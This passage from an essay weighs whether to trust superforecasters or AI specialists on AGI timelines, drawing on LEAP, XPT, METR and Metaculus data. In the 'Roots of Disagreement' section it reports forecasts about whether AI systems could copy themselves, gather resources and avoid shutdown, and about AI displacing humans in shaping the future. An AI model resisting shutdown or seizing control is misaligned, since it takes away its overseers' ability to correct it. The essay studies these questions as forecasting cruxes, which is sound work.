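LEAP also covers nearer events. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks it completes 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what the record would be at the end of the year, and the median forecasts were 3.5 hours from superforecasters, 3.4 from experts and 3 from the public.

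On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for December and brought the record to within half an hour of the other two forecasts, with more than seven months to go.

Going from 1.5 hours to 3.5 by the end of the year would have meant doubling about every seven months. Instead, the record doubled in 18 days, although this reflects when METR tested a new model more than how fast the technology was improving. The question stays open until the end of 2026. Superforecasters and experts will be nearly right if the record rises by less than half an hour after May, but one more doubling would take it past six hours. Both groups therefore probably forecast too low again, but a miss wouldn't show which group forecasts better, because they gave almost the same answer.

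In the fifth wave of LEAP, published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on ForecastBench, a test on which AI systems and people forecast the same events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since reported that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. That falls short of beating them, and Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from July 2024, when individual superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. The objection is reasonable, since teamwork and updating are a large part of what made superforecasters good. The dispute also shows that people can disagree about whether an event has happened even when the question looks precise.

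### What superforecasters' revisions show

Superforecasters have repeatedly had to raise their expectations of AI. If Clara can predict which way they will revise their forecasts next, she shouldn't adopt the current ones without adjustment.

The reason is a basic rule of probability. A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one:

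p(now) = E[p(later)]

Suppose Clara thinks there is a 60% chance that superforecasters will raise their forecast of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 14% over the next year, and a 40% chance that they will lower it to 9%. On average, she expects their forecast next year to be 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 9% = 12%. If she trusts that better-informed forecast more than today's, she should use 12% now rather than wait for them to revise theirs.

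A forecaster who follows the rule will still change her mind, often by a lot, but she won't know in advance whether the change will be up or down. An upward revision is a sign of a mistake only when revisions keep going the same way and someone could have predicted that they would.

When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact by 2040, superforecasters' average forecast rose by 0.39 levels and experts' by 0.20. Because the deadline is fixed, a forecaster who learned nothing new should have lowered her forecast slightly as the months passed, so both groups must have learned something that more than offset this decline.

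Healthy updating could explain why superforecasters moved further than experts. They had given the Olympiad gold a much lower probability, and people who are more surprised by an event should change their minds more. Of the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% rose by more than one level, 11% fell by more than one level, and the rest stayed within one level. If the panel had been steadily correcting an obvious bias, fewer people should also have moved down.

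On the other hand, superforecasters' new average of 7.89 is almost the same as the experts' 7.86 from nine months earlier, so a guess in 2025 that superforecasters would follow the experts would have been right. The revision also went in the same direction as the changes superforecasters had to make on MATH after Minerva, and in the direction the XPT results implied it should. This pattern suggests that they have been slow to take in news about AI.

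One revision isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The panelists all read the same news, so their revisions together count as little more than one observation, and even an unbiased group will revise upwards in many individual years. The earlier misses on benchmarks make a lag more likely, but the Metaculus tournament shows that forecasters can correct this kind of bias, and superforecasters may have done so by now. If their average rises again in the next wave or two without any surprising news about AI, a lag will be the better explanation.

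For now, Clara has reason to make a small correction, though the weight she gives superforecasters affects her estimate far more. If she gives them half the weight, adjusting their figure from 10% to 12% raises her probability of AGI by 2035 from 25% to 27%.

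## Whether an AGI date can be forecast and scored at all

The fifth premise of the argument for deference is that forecasting skill can improve a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Disagreement about what AGI means threatens this premise less than people often suppose, because forecasters can choose a definition and stick to it. The bigger problems are that nobody can yet score such a forecast and that the past may contain nothing similar enough to base one on.

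### Rival rules for deciding that AGI has arrived

According to Sempere, his colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to pin down "human-level AGI". Three rules lie behind widely cited dates. In the XPT, AGI arrives when Nick Bostrom affirms that it exists. In LEAP, it arrives when most panelists agree that a commercial system meets the Forecasting Research Institute's standard. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question that opened in January 2020, uses a list of tests. A single system must:

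- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which ask what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Suppose that in 2032 a company starts selling a system called Juniper. It outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it costs eight times as much as they do. Bostrom tells an interviewer that it is AGI. Nobody has tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, because its customers use it to write contracts and code.

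| Rule | Who decides | Is Juniper AGI in 2032? |
|---|---|---|
| XPT | Bostrom | Yes |
| Metaculus, January 2020 | Anyone who sees a public demonstration, or the developers if their claim is credible | Not yet, because nobody has shown that it can play the game |
| LEAP | A majority of the panel | No, because it costs more than five times as much as human labour |

If the price halves every year, Juniper will meet LEAP's limit in 2033. The Metaculus question could stay open for years after that, until someone runs the test on an old video game. Even a forecaster who foresaw every detail of Juniper would need to give a different date under each rule.

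The XPT's rule is the easiest to apply, but it makes the date depend on how Nick Bostrom uses the term "AGI". In March 2026 his homepage, as copied by Longterm Wiki, described the birth of superintelligence as "presumably not very far off", which leaves open whether he would call any existing system AGI. Bostrom was born in 1973, so someone else would probably have to decide whether AGI exists in the 2090s.

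Tests are more precise, but they can measure the wrong thing. Metaculus later renamed its 2020 question, now titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and has a harder question about "general AI". The harder one includes a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Manifold betting market that copies it. Even this test may be too easy. *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a tiny Manifold market, gave a 76% chance that its author won't consider the system that passes to be AGI. Tests also still require human judgment. If people dispute whether a system has met the 2020 criteria, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

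Clara can avoid most of this problem by choosing the rule that fits her decision. If she wants to know when office jobs will be at risk, LEAP's cost limit is useful. If she is worried about how someone could misuse a very capable system, Juniper matters as soon as it exists, whatever it costs. But she can't take a date forecast under one rule and use it for another.

### What has resolved so far

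Neither of Metaculus's two main AGI questions had resolved by late July 2026, when its median forecasts were August 2028 for the 2020 question and October 2032 for the harder one.

The median forecast for the harder question moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to July 2032 that August and June 2033 by the end of October, without anyone being scored. Some of those forecasters must have been more accurate than others, but nobody can tell which. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is scheduled to resolve on 24 December 2199.

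Questions with a deadline resolve on time. Metaculus asked whether a major AI lab would claim during 2025 to have developed AGI, and forecasters gave this a 1% chance that autumn. But that question is about what a company says, not whether AGI exists. A run of correct "no" answers to one-year questions also does little to distinguish a forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 from one who expects it in 2060. The XPT's first AGI deadline isn't until 2030.

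Sempere also points out that a prize may be worth little by the time the question resolves. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will bring unimaginable wealth will hardly need the prize, so they do better by betting against that outcome. Organisers who want to reward accuracy on AGI therefore need something they can measure sooner, or at least more easily.

### Letting a panel decide

One substitute is to let a panel vote on whether the event has happened, as LEAP's AGI question does. If the Forecasting Research Institute later polls the panel, it can score the forecasts against the result. This settles who decides, but the forecasts are then predictions of the panel's future opinion.

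A forecast of a vote is easily mistaken for a forecast of the event, and the institute made this mistake on another question. In LEAP's first waves, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, then asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. Its report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that 23% was actually the share of panelists the average expert expected to choose that scenario.

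Suppose Hana thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks that "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. Her probability that "rapid" wins the vote is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

or 36%, well above her own 23%.

The institute had asked for a different quantity, the share of panelists who would choose "rapid". If Hana expects that share to be 86% in a rapid world and 20% otherwise, her expected share, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, is about 35%. That is her best answer if the penalty is the squared error, as it was in LEAP. If the penalty were the size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the share she is most likely to see.

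Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and the question ran to three and a half pages. A superforecaster who took part later admitted he had misread it. So nobody knows which interpretation of the question the 23% figure reflects.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended asking about the panel by saying that it can score those answers in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress was. It also said that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted this as a fair point about a report with 18 questions, but wanted the institute to ask people directly what they believe and add the scoreable question separately. That seems clearly better, and it would take one extra question.

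Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to the survey's scenarios. Panelists had only three to choose from, and even the slow one had household robots loading dishwashers in some homes by the end of 2030. Panelists who expected less progress than that had no option that matched their forecast.

The AGI question was clearer, since it asked for the probability of a majority vote. The gap between the vote and the event also matters less for that question because the probability was high. Someone with Hana's 90% and 20% who gave the median answer of 80% would privately put AGI before 2100 at about 86%. If she had instead given 23% as the chance of a vote for rapid progress, her private probability of rapid progress would have been only about 4%.

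The AGI date is easier to distort. If a panel takes five years to accept that AGI exists, a correct forecast that the vote will come in 2047 means that the system arrived in 2042. Panelists who have forecast a late date may also be reluctant to vote that AGI came early. LEAP's planned surveys end in 2028, so somebody would have to reassemble the panel for a vote in the 2040s, probably with many new members.

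### Rewarding people for predicting one another

For its most distant questions, the XPT used reciprocal scoring, a method set out in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, divide them into two separate teams and ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Closer predictions win bigger prizes. Scoring depends only on the forecasts, so the organisers can pay out straight away, whether or not the event ever happens.

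This can encourage honesty if everyone expects everyone else to be honest. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each team expects the other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural place for them to meet. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, each forecaster tries to keep this total small:

α(f − θ)² + π(f − m)² + C(e)

Here f is her forecast, θ is the truth, m is the other forecasters' average, α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is the average of her estimates of θ and m, weighted by α and π respectively. Under the model's assumption that each forecaster's evidence is noisy but unbiased, she should expect the others' average to equal her own estimate of θ, so she reports what she believes.

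That assumption may well be false for AGI. Suppose nearly everyone on both teams has read the same arguments and expects AGI in 2060, but Ivan has good reasons to expect it in 2040. He should say 2050 if he cares equally about the truth and the prize, and 2056 if he cares four times as much about the prize. The people who say 2060 will win the most money, and their scores will look excellent even if AGI arrives in 2040.

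Karger and colleagues address this problem by using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9^50), so a forecaster who has read it should use it. But a larger team won't help if Ivan's advantage is an argument that everyone has read and most people reject.

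Forecasters could also coordinate on an answer that takes no research. If three people are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and all say zero, they match as well as if they had all done weeks of research. Karger and colleagues show that this outcome is no longer stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster will always do the work and that careful researchers will reach the same answer. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that, now that the XPT's medians are public, participants in another tournament could guess that the other team will stay close to them.

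Some evidence suggests that the method works over short periods. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast things like COVID cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third had prizes drawn at random. When the researchers scored central estimates, the first two groups were about equally accurate and both beat the third. When they scored the whole range of each forecast, the group rewarded for matching the panel did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

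This shows that reciprocal scoring can make people try harder on questions about the next few weeks, where effort helps, but it can't show that the method works on AGI, where the whole panel could share a mistake for decades. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves acknowledge that the benefits may be limited to planning one to five years ahead.

Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38% over the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). They may have learned from one another, or just become better at guessing one another's answers, which the tournament's reciprocal scoring rewarded. The AI specialists were scored the same way and the standard deviation of their dates grew by 35%, so reciprocal scoring doesn't force people to agree, though there were only nine specialists. Either way,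 readers shouldn't treat the superforecasters' agreement as a sign that they were right.

### Whether a record elsewhere counts for anything

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument would apply even if scoring were easy. They think there are only three ways to persuade a sceptic to accept a probability. One is to point to how often similar things have happened, as car insurers do. Another is to derive the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for huge asteroid impacts because they know how the frequency of impacts depends on size. The third is to ask the sceptic to trust a forecaster's track record.

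They argue that human extinction caused by AI has no fitting reference class and no such theory, and that a track record on other subjects can't make up for this. They imagine a forecaster who is very good at calling elections and announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her success with elections is no reason to believe her about aliens.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize the use of extinction probabilities in public policy, but much of their argument also applies to AGI dates. AGI has never happened before. The best-known theories of when it will arrive assume that it needs roughly as much computation as a human brain, and they call such assumptions far more tenuous than those about asteroids. Superforecasters' track record is also mostly in politics and economics.

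But the alien example understates the case for deferring to superforecasters. The election forecaster has a record on only one subject, while superforecasters did well on hundreds of questions across very different subjects. That is some evidence that their skill extends to new ones, though the XPT's benchmark questions suggest that much of it doesn't carry over to AI. People also reject the alien forecast because they start out almost certain that no aliens will land. Clara starts at 50% on AGI by 2035, so she needs much less evidence to change her mind.

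Another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case hardly applies to AGI. They point out that track records can't reveal errors on tiny probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never goes below 1%. If the events had every probability from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster had the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

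This is a serious problem for someone comparing a 1% risk of extinction with a one-in-a-million risk, but most disputes about AGI involve much larger probabilities. If the true chance of some kind of event were 50%, then after about twenty independent cases, a forecaster who always said 10% would almost certainly have a worse Brier score than one who always said 50%. With AGI, however, there will be only one case to score.

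### Replies to the objection

Tetlock thinks that events which seem unique usually belong to some reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Greece leaving the eurozone, which no country had ever done. A forecaster could still compare it with failed negotiations, with countries withdrawing from international agreements, or with forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this works in geopolitics but think extinction caused by AI is far more unusual. AGI seems to fall in between, since people are deliberately trying to build it, as they have with many past technologies.

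A Metaculus employee published a reply to their essay, arguing that probabilities are useful even without a clear reference class because they make disagreements precise and show how opinion changes. For example, Metaculus asked in December 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The community's forecast rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some commentators were still saying that Russia wouldn't invade. Russia invaded on 24 February.

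That is a good example of forecasting an event with few close precedents, but troops were already gathering at the border and the answer came within weeks. The reply is more convincing about why it is useful to state a probability than about whose probability to trust. The employee suggests trusting people less if the pace of AI progress keeps surprising them. This is sensible, but it judges people by their record on AI, so it doesn't support deferring to them because of their geopolitical record.

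A better reply is that AGI has measurable trends leading up to it, which an alien landing doesn't. One is METR's 80% time horizon, which reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, would take a little over nine doublings. That would happen in mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in late 2031 if it doubled every seven.

However, forecasters can get an AGI date from a trend only if they know which point on it counts as AGI. LEAP's superforecasters expected an eight-hour horizon in 2028 but gave a conditional median of 2047 for AGI. Most of that 19-year gap must come from judgments about what long software tasks leave out, which forecasters can't settle using METR's trend.

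Trends in computing power have the same limitation. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, partly by comparison with the brain, and when somebody will be able to afford it. Cotra's inputs in 2020 gave a 46% chance that this would happen by 2050. With some of the XPT superforecasters' forecasts as inputs, the model gives about 20%, although Hadshar warns against treating this as the superforecasters' own view. So people can accept the same model and still disagree by about a factor of two because they use different inputs.

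### How the choice of reference class changes the date

One XPT team wrote that its members disagreed about AGI mainly because some projected from very recent trends while others took a longer view. On the longer view, AI was about 75 years old and had a history of optimistic predictions that failed. The team also cited three starting points collected by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Hadshar reproduces the figures:

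| Starting point | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions of AI experts | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Biological anchors | Over 10% | About 50% by 2055 | 80% |
| "Semi-informative priors", based on how long people have tried to build AGI without success | 8% | 13% | 20% |

The starting points differ by only 12 percentage points for 2036, but by 60 for 2100. Someone who used only the last row would think AGI probably won't arrive this century.

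Even a single method can give very different dates. A simple rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that if something hasn't happened in n years of trying, the chance that it will happen within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

If attempts to build AGI began in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field of AI its name, then by 2026 they have gone 70 years without success. The chance of AGI by 2035 is then 9 / 80, or about 11%, and doesn't reach 50% until 2097. But earlier researchers had little of the computing power or data that modern methods need, so perhaps the attempts really began in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. With only 14 years of failure, the chance by 2035 is 9 / 24, or about 38%, and it reaches 50% in 2041.

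Both starting years are defensible, and the choice between them moves the median by 56 years. If Clara can't decide, she can give them equal weight, which makes the chance of AGI by 2035 about 24%. A large part of superforecasters' work is weighing imperfect reference classes like this, so it's reasonable to expect them to be better at it than most people. But their tournament scores come from questions where the usual reference classes mostly worked, so we can't tell from those scores whether they would put the right weight on 1956.

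All of the reference classes could also be misleading. Sempere suspects that forecasters of AI often don't have the correct hypothesis in mind, and notes that observers generally failed to predict the rise of large language models. He would still use probabilities, because alternatives such as writing scenarios may depend even more on knowing roughly what is coming. Clara can allow for missing hypotheses by assigning some probability to dates earlier and later than any of her methods suggest.

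## Whether AI specialists or other forecasters deserve more trust

However uncertain AGI dates are, Clara has to rely on someone's judgment, even if only her own. Besides superforecasters, she could turn to AI specialists, to the few people who know AI and forecast well, or to AI systems built for forecasting. Specialists are probably better judges of how fast the technology is improving. Their advantage is smaller on the other factors that determine when AGI arrives, and the way people come to work on AI may bias their forecasts toward dates that are too early.

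### How much a forecaster needs to know about AI

One critic of deferring to superforecasters places questions on a spectrum from geopolitics, where generalists do well, to chess, where a master will predict the best move better than any superforecaster. The critic thinks a question's place on the spectrum depends mostly on how specialised and complex it is, rather than on how soon it resolves, and isn't sure where AGI timelines belong.

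One reason to think AI specialists are closer to chess experts than to geopolitical experts is that generalists start out knowing more about geopolitics than about AI. Anyone who has followed the news for years has a passable idea of how governments and armies behave, but in 2022 few people outside machine learning had a similar grasp of that field.

In their review of forecasters and experts, technicalities and colleagues suggest that subject knowledge may help forecasters more in machine learning than in other fields. For example, predicting which abilities will appear as models get larger takes some understanding of how the models work. The reviewers would recruit machine learning researchers who are keen on forecasting and keep the ones who score well. They had only 40% confidence in this idea in March 2022, but the XPT later gave it some support, since the experts did better than superforecasters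 on the AI benchmark questions.

Predicting when AGI will arrive involves several kinds of questions, and nobody has a record of scored forecasts on all of them. One question for AI specialists is whether ten times as much computing power will make a model good at month-long projects. Whether governments will restrict the largest data centres is much more like the questions in forecasting tournaments, and how long investors will keep funding AI development falls somewhere in between. Under some definitions of AGI, the date also depends on how quickly companies adopt the technology.

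Clara could therefore ask each group about the part it knows best. Suppose specialists give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance if nothing slows progress down, and a 20% chance if regulation or a loss of funding does. Superforecasters put the chance of such a slowdown at 25%. (All three numbers are invented.) Then her probability is

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50

or 50%. This still asks superforecasters to look nine years ahead, but at least it asks them about politics and money.

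### Whether superforecasters know the arguments

A former Metaculus employee who often asked superforecasters and other professional forecasters about AI found that many were barely aware of the arguments that it might transform or threaten the world, and had no interest in discussing them. When someone suggested that these forecasters simply disagreed, the former employee replied that they couldn't say what was wrong with the arguments, as people who disagreed would be able to.

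Peter McCluskey, who took part in the XPT as a superforecaster, had a similar experience. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, he recalls that many superforecasters thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who was mystified by how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation, the person began to think the problem might be solvable.

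Suspecting hype in 2022 was understandable, because people had been overselling AI for decades. McCluskey thinks the field had recently made a rare switch from overstating its progress to understating it, and that anyone who followed AI through headlines would have missed the change. Specialists might notice such a change first.

He wasn't impressed by the experts either. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and thought the organisers had chosen experts because they had a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk. He believed he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and wondered whether most changes of mind during the tournament were "the blind leading the blind". But he saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants. Another participant, from the sceptical side, complained that the people worried about AI mostly had a surface-level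 understanding of machine learning.

These are anecdotes, and people who find an argument convincing often think that anyone who rejects it hasn't understood it. McCluskey's account is also about 2022, and superforecasters' dates have since caught up with the experts'. The complaints mix two kinds of ignorance. A forecaster could predict AGI's arrival well without having heard the arguments that AI might turn against people, but probably not without knowing how quickly models are improving and having considered that AI might speed up AI research.

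### What happened when the two sides argued

If superforecasters gave late dates out of ignorance, arguing with specialists should have made their dates earlier. The XPT was a weak test of this. Hadshar reports that the standard deviation of answers about when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists fell by 42% among superforecasters and rose by 207% among AI specialists. The dates for advanced AI also converged among superforecasters and spread out among specialists.

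The second figure is based on answers from only five AI specialists. If five people say 44%, 45%, 46%, 47% and 48%, and the last one changes her answer to 56%, the standard deviation triples. So the specialists' growing disagreement could be due to one person. The superforecasters' convergence is more reliable because about 30 of them answered, though reciprocal scoring may have caused some of it.

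Superforecasters also outnumbered the specialists in many of the discussions. According to McCluskey, 33 superforecasters, two specialists and five other experts answered an optional question about the most computing power anyone would use in an AI experiment. He suspects that the imbalance put mild pressure on the specialists to conform. He also says the debates covered 59 questions and lasted nearly three months, though most of the useful discussion happened in the first couple of weeks.

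On at least one question, debate brought the AI specialists closer to the sceptics but may not have made their forecast more accurate. McCluskey reports that the specialists cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million, not far from the sceptics' $100 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 and its assumptions about growth imply a cost of about $470 million to $5.6 billion by 2030. By that standard, the specialists' forecast went from too high to too low.

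*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more serious attempt to resolve the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking by video, and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The table gives each group's median answers.

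| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nine superforecasters, two domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
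| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

By the end, participants could summarise the other side's arguments well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says he has seen no evidence that they would have agreed after 1,000 hours. The concerned group's forecasts fell slightly, but not only because of the sceptics. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, three of them citing the greater attention policymakers and the public were paying to AI's dangers after the release of GPT-4.

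This is good evidence that people can understand the case for AI risk and still reject it. But the institute recruited participants because they disagreed, so its nine superforecasters were unusually unlikely to be persuaded. Their responses can't show how a typical superforecaster would react to 80 hours of study.

The project shows even less about AGI dates. The institute chose people for their views on catastrophe, and both groups were about 90% confident of very powerful AI by 2100. Forecasters with medians of 2040 and 2080 could both give that figure, so the groups may have disagreed widely about timing. The 405-year gap in the last row of the table is about when AI would take control of the future, which could be long after AGI arrives. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, while the concerned group was more willing to trust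 theoretical arguments with several steps. Those habits would affect forecasts of AGI dates too, and neither reflects a lack of knowledge.

The groups also didn't expect the next few years to settle their dispute. The best question they found was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics gave such a finding only about a 1% chance. It would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%, so they expected the question to add only about 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 percentage points to it.

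A better test of the ignorance explanation would be to choose superforecasters at random, teach half of them about AI for 50 hours, and compare the two halves' forecasts of when AGI will arrive. If the forecasts differed by only a year or two, critics could no longer blame lack of knowledge.

### Why specialists' dates may be too early

People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it. Suppose 100 equally well-informed students consider a career in AI. Twenty expect AGI in 2030, 60 in 2050 and 20 in 2070, so their average forecast is 2050. If ten of the first group, six of the second and none of the third enter the field, the entrants' average is about 2038 and their median is 2030, even though they know no more than the students who stayed out.

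Superforecasters earned the label for reasons unrelated to their views on AI, so their forecasts don't have this bias. Some people therefore see their forecasts as a test of the specialists' arguments, because good arguments for an early date should persuade intelligent outsiders who are good at weighing evidence. The test is sensible as long as the superforecasters pay attention to the arguments, but McCluskey complains that many of them didn't.

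Money is another possible source of bias, for employees who own shares in an AI company as well as for the company itself. It is also hard to check specialists' past accuracy. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) points out that the most famous people in AI rarely make specific predictions and rarely update the ones they do make. A chief executive who says every year that AGI is "a few years away" will never have a bad Brier score. (FutureSearch sells AI forecasts, so it has its own reason to prefer precise ones.)

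However, none of this shows that specialists as a group exaggerate. The XPT's experts also expected too little progress on the benchmarks, and the experts on the LEAP panel now give a slightly later AGI date than superforecasters do. LEAP's experts include economists and policy researchers, who have less at stake than people at AI companies. It is more reasonable to suspect bias in company leaders and in people who chose their careers because they thought AGI was close.

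### Starting from superforecasters and adjusting

One defender of deference accepts that superforecasters predicted AI benchmark results badly, but suggests that Clara start from their forecasts and move towards those of specialists who had scored better, as far as the evidence justifies. The defender asks for someone to work out how large that adjustment should be.

Roughly, the XPT's four benchmark results favour the experts by 2.5 to 1 if together they count as one piece of evidence, and by about 8 to 1 if they count as two. The table shows how confident Clara should then be that the experts have the better picture of AI progress.

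| Where Clara starts | If the results favour experts 2.5 to 1 | If they favour experts 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 in favour of superforecasters | 45% | 73% |
| Even | 71% | 89% |

Starting with equal trust in AI specialists and superforecasters is easier to defend than favoring either group, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate across all subjects.

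But those percentages are about which group better understood roughly three years of progress in language models. The defender rightly asks whether doing better on that kind of question earns a group trust on broader ones. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance that the group with the better understanding of AI progress is also the better guide to AGI dates, and that otherwise the two groups are equally likely to be better. The 89% then becomes 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 69%, and the four figures in the table now range from 48% to 69%, a modest lean towards the experts.

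Choosing between LEAP's two groups now makes little difference, because their conditional medians are only three years apart. Clara's answer depends much more on how she weighs both groups against individual specialists who expect AGI much sooner.

### People who know AI and forecast well

Some of those individuals also have forecasting records, so critics can't dismiss them as specialists who never learned to think in probabilities. Samotsvety is the best-known group. In the CSET-Foretell tournament, a team including Samotsvety member Misha Yagudin had a relative Brier score four times better than that of the official "top forecaster" team, according to the review he co-wrote. Samotsvety's published forecast, which gives an 81% chance of AGI by 2100, predates GPT-4, so it shouldn't count as the group's current view.

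The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has more recent forecasts. Its best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, who also wrote AI Impacts' review of the Good Judgment Project's evidence, and Eli Lifland, who became known through forecasting competitions. In a forum exchange about the scenario's title, which people often take as the group's prediction, a commenter put Kokotajlo's median at the time of writing at 2028 and Lifland's at 2031. Lifland, posting as elifland, explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began.

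In summer 2026 the group was forecasting an earlier milestone, the "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's simplest method starts from how much AI speeds programmers up. If they work u times as fast with AI, and u − 1 doubles every d months, the speed-up reaches a target U after

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)) months

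His median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target speed-up of 20. These imply a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. His colleague Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that it will arrive by January 2030.

The present speed-up is very uncertain. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low, while Anthropic staff estimated about 4 in an internal survey. With the same doubling time and target, starting from 1.04 would delay the milestone to spring 2030, and starting from 4 would bring it forward to autumn 2027. So even a very pessimistic starting figure adds only two years. The forecast depends much more on whether the doubling continues, and we can't settle that by learning more about today's tools.

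These dates aren't directly comparable with LEAP's, because an automated coder isn't AGI and the group's forecasts assume that progress goes as fast as is technically possible, without government action to slow it. Clara would have to add her own estimate of the chance of a slowdown. The forecasters also aren't independent. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of 5 months, longer than he inferred from the survey data, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher.

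The group has graded its own predictions, and it counts one about public concern as its biggest miss. It estimates that AI progress has gone at about 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so the scenario was only a little too fast. Lifland's handling of an earlier model is a good example of what forecasting skill can add. The model's date for a similar milestone was December 2028, but he used 2030 to allow for unnoticed mistakes, and he now thinks 2030 looks closer to correct.

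Anyone choosing which AI specialists to trust today is likely to choose those whose past forecasts now look good. Suppose 64 people each make six yes-or-no predictions about AI by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get all six right, and that person may well be the one people quote. Critics of superforecasters can make this mistake. One critic noted that the top entrants in a 2025 AI forecasting competition all seemed to be specialists, but admitted to having noticed only familiar names and not knowing whether any superforecasters had taken part.

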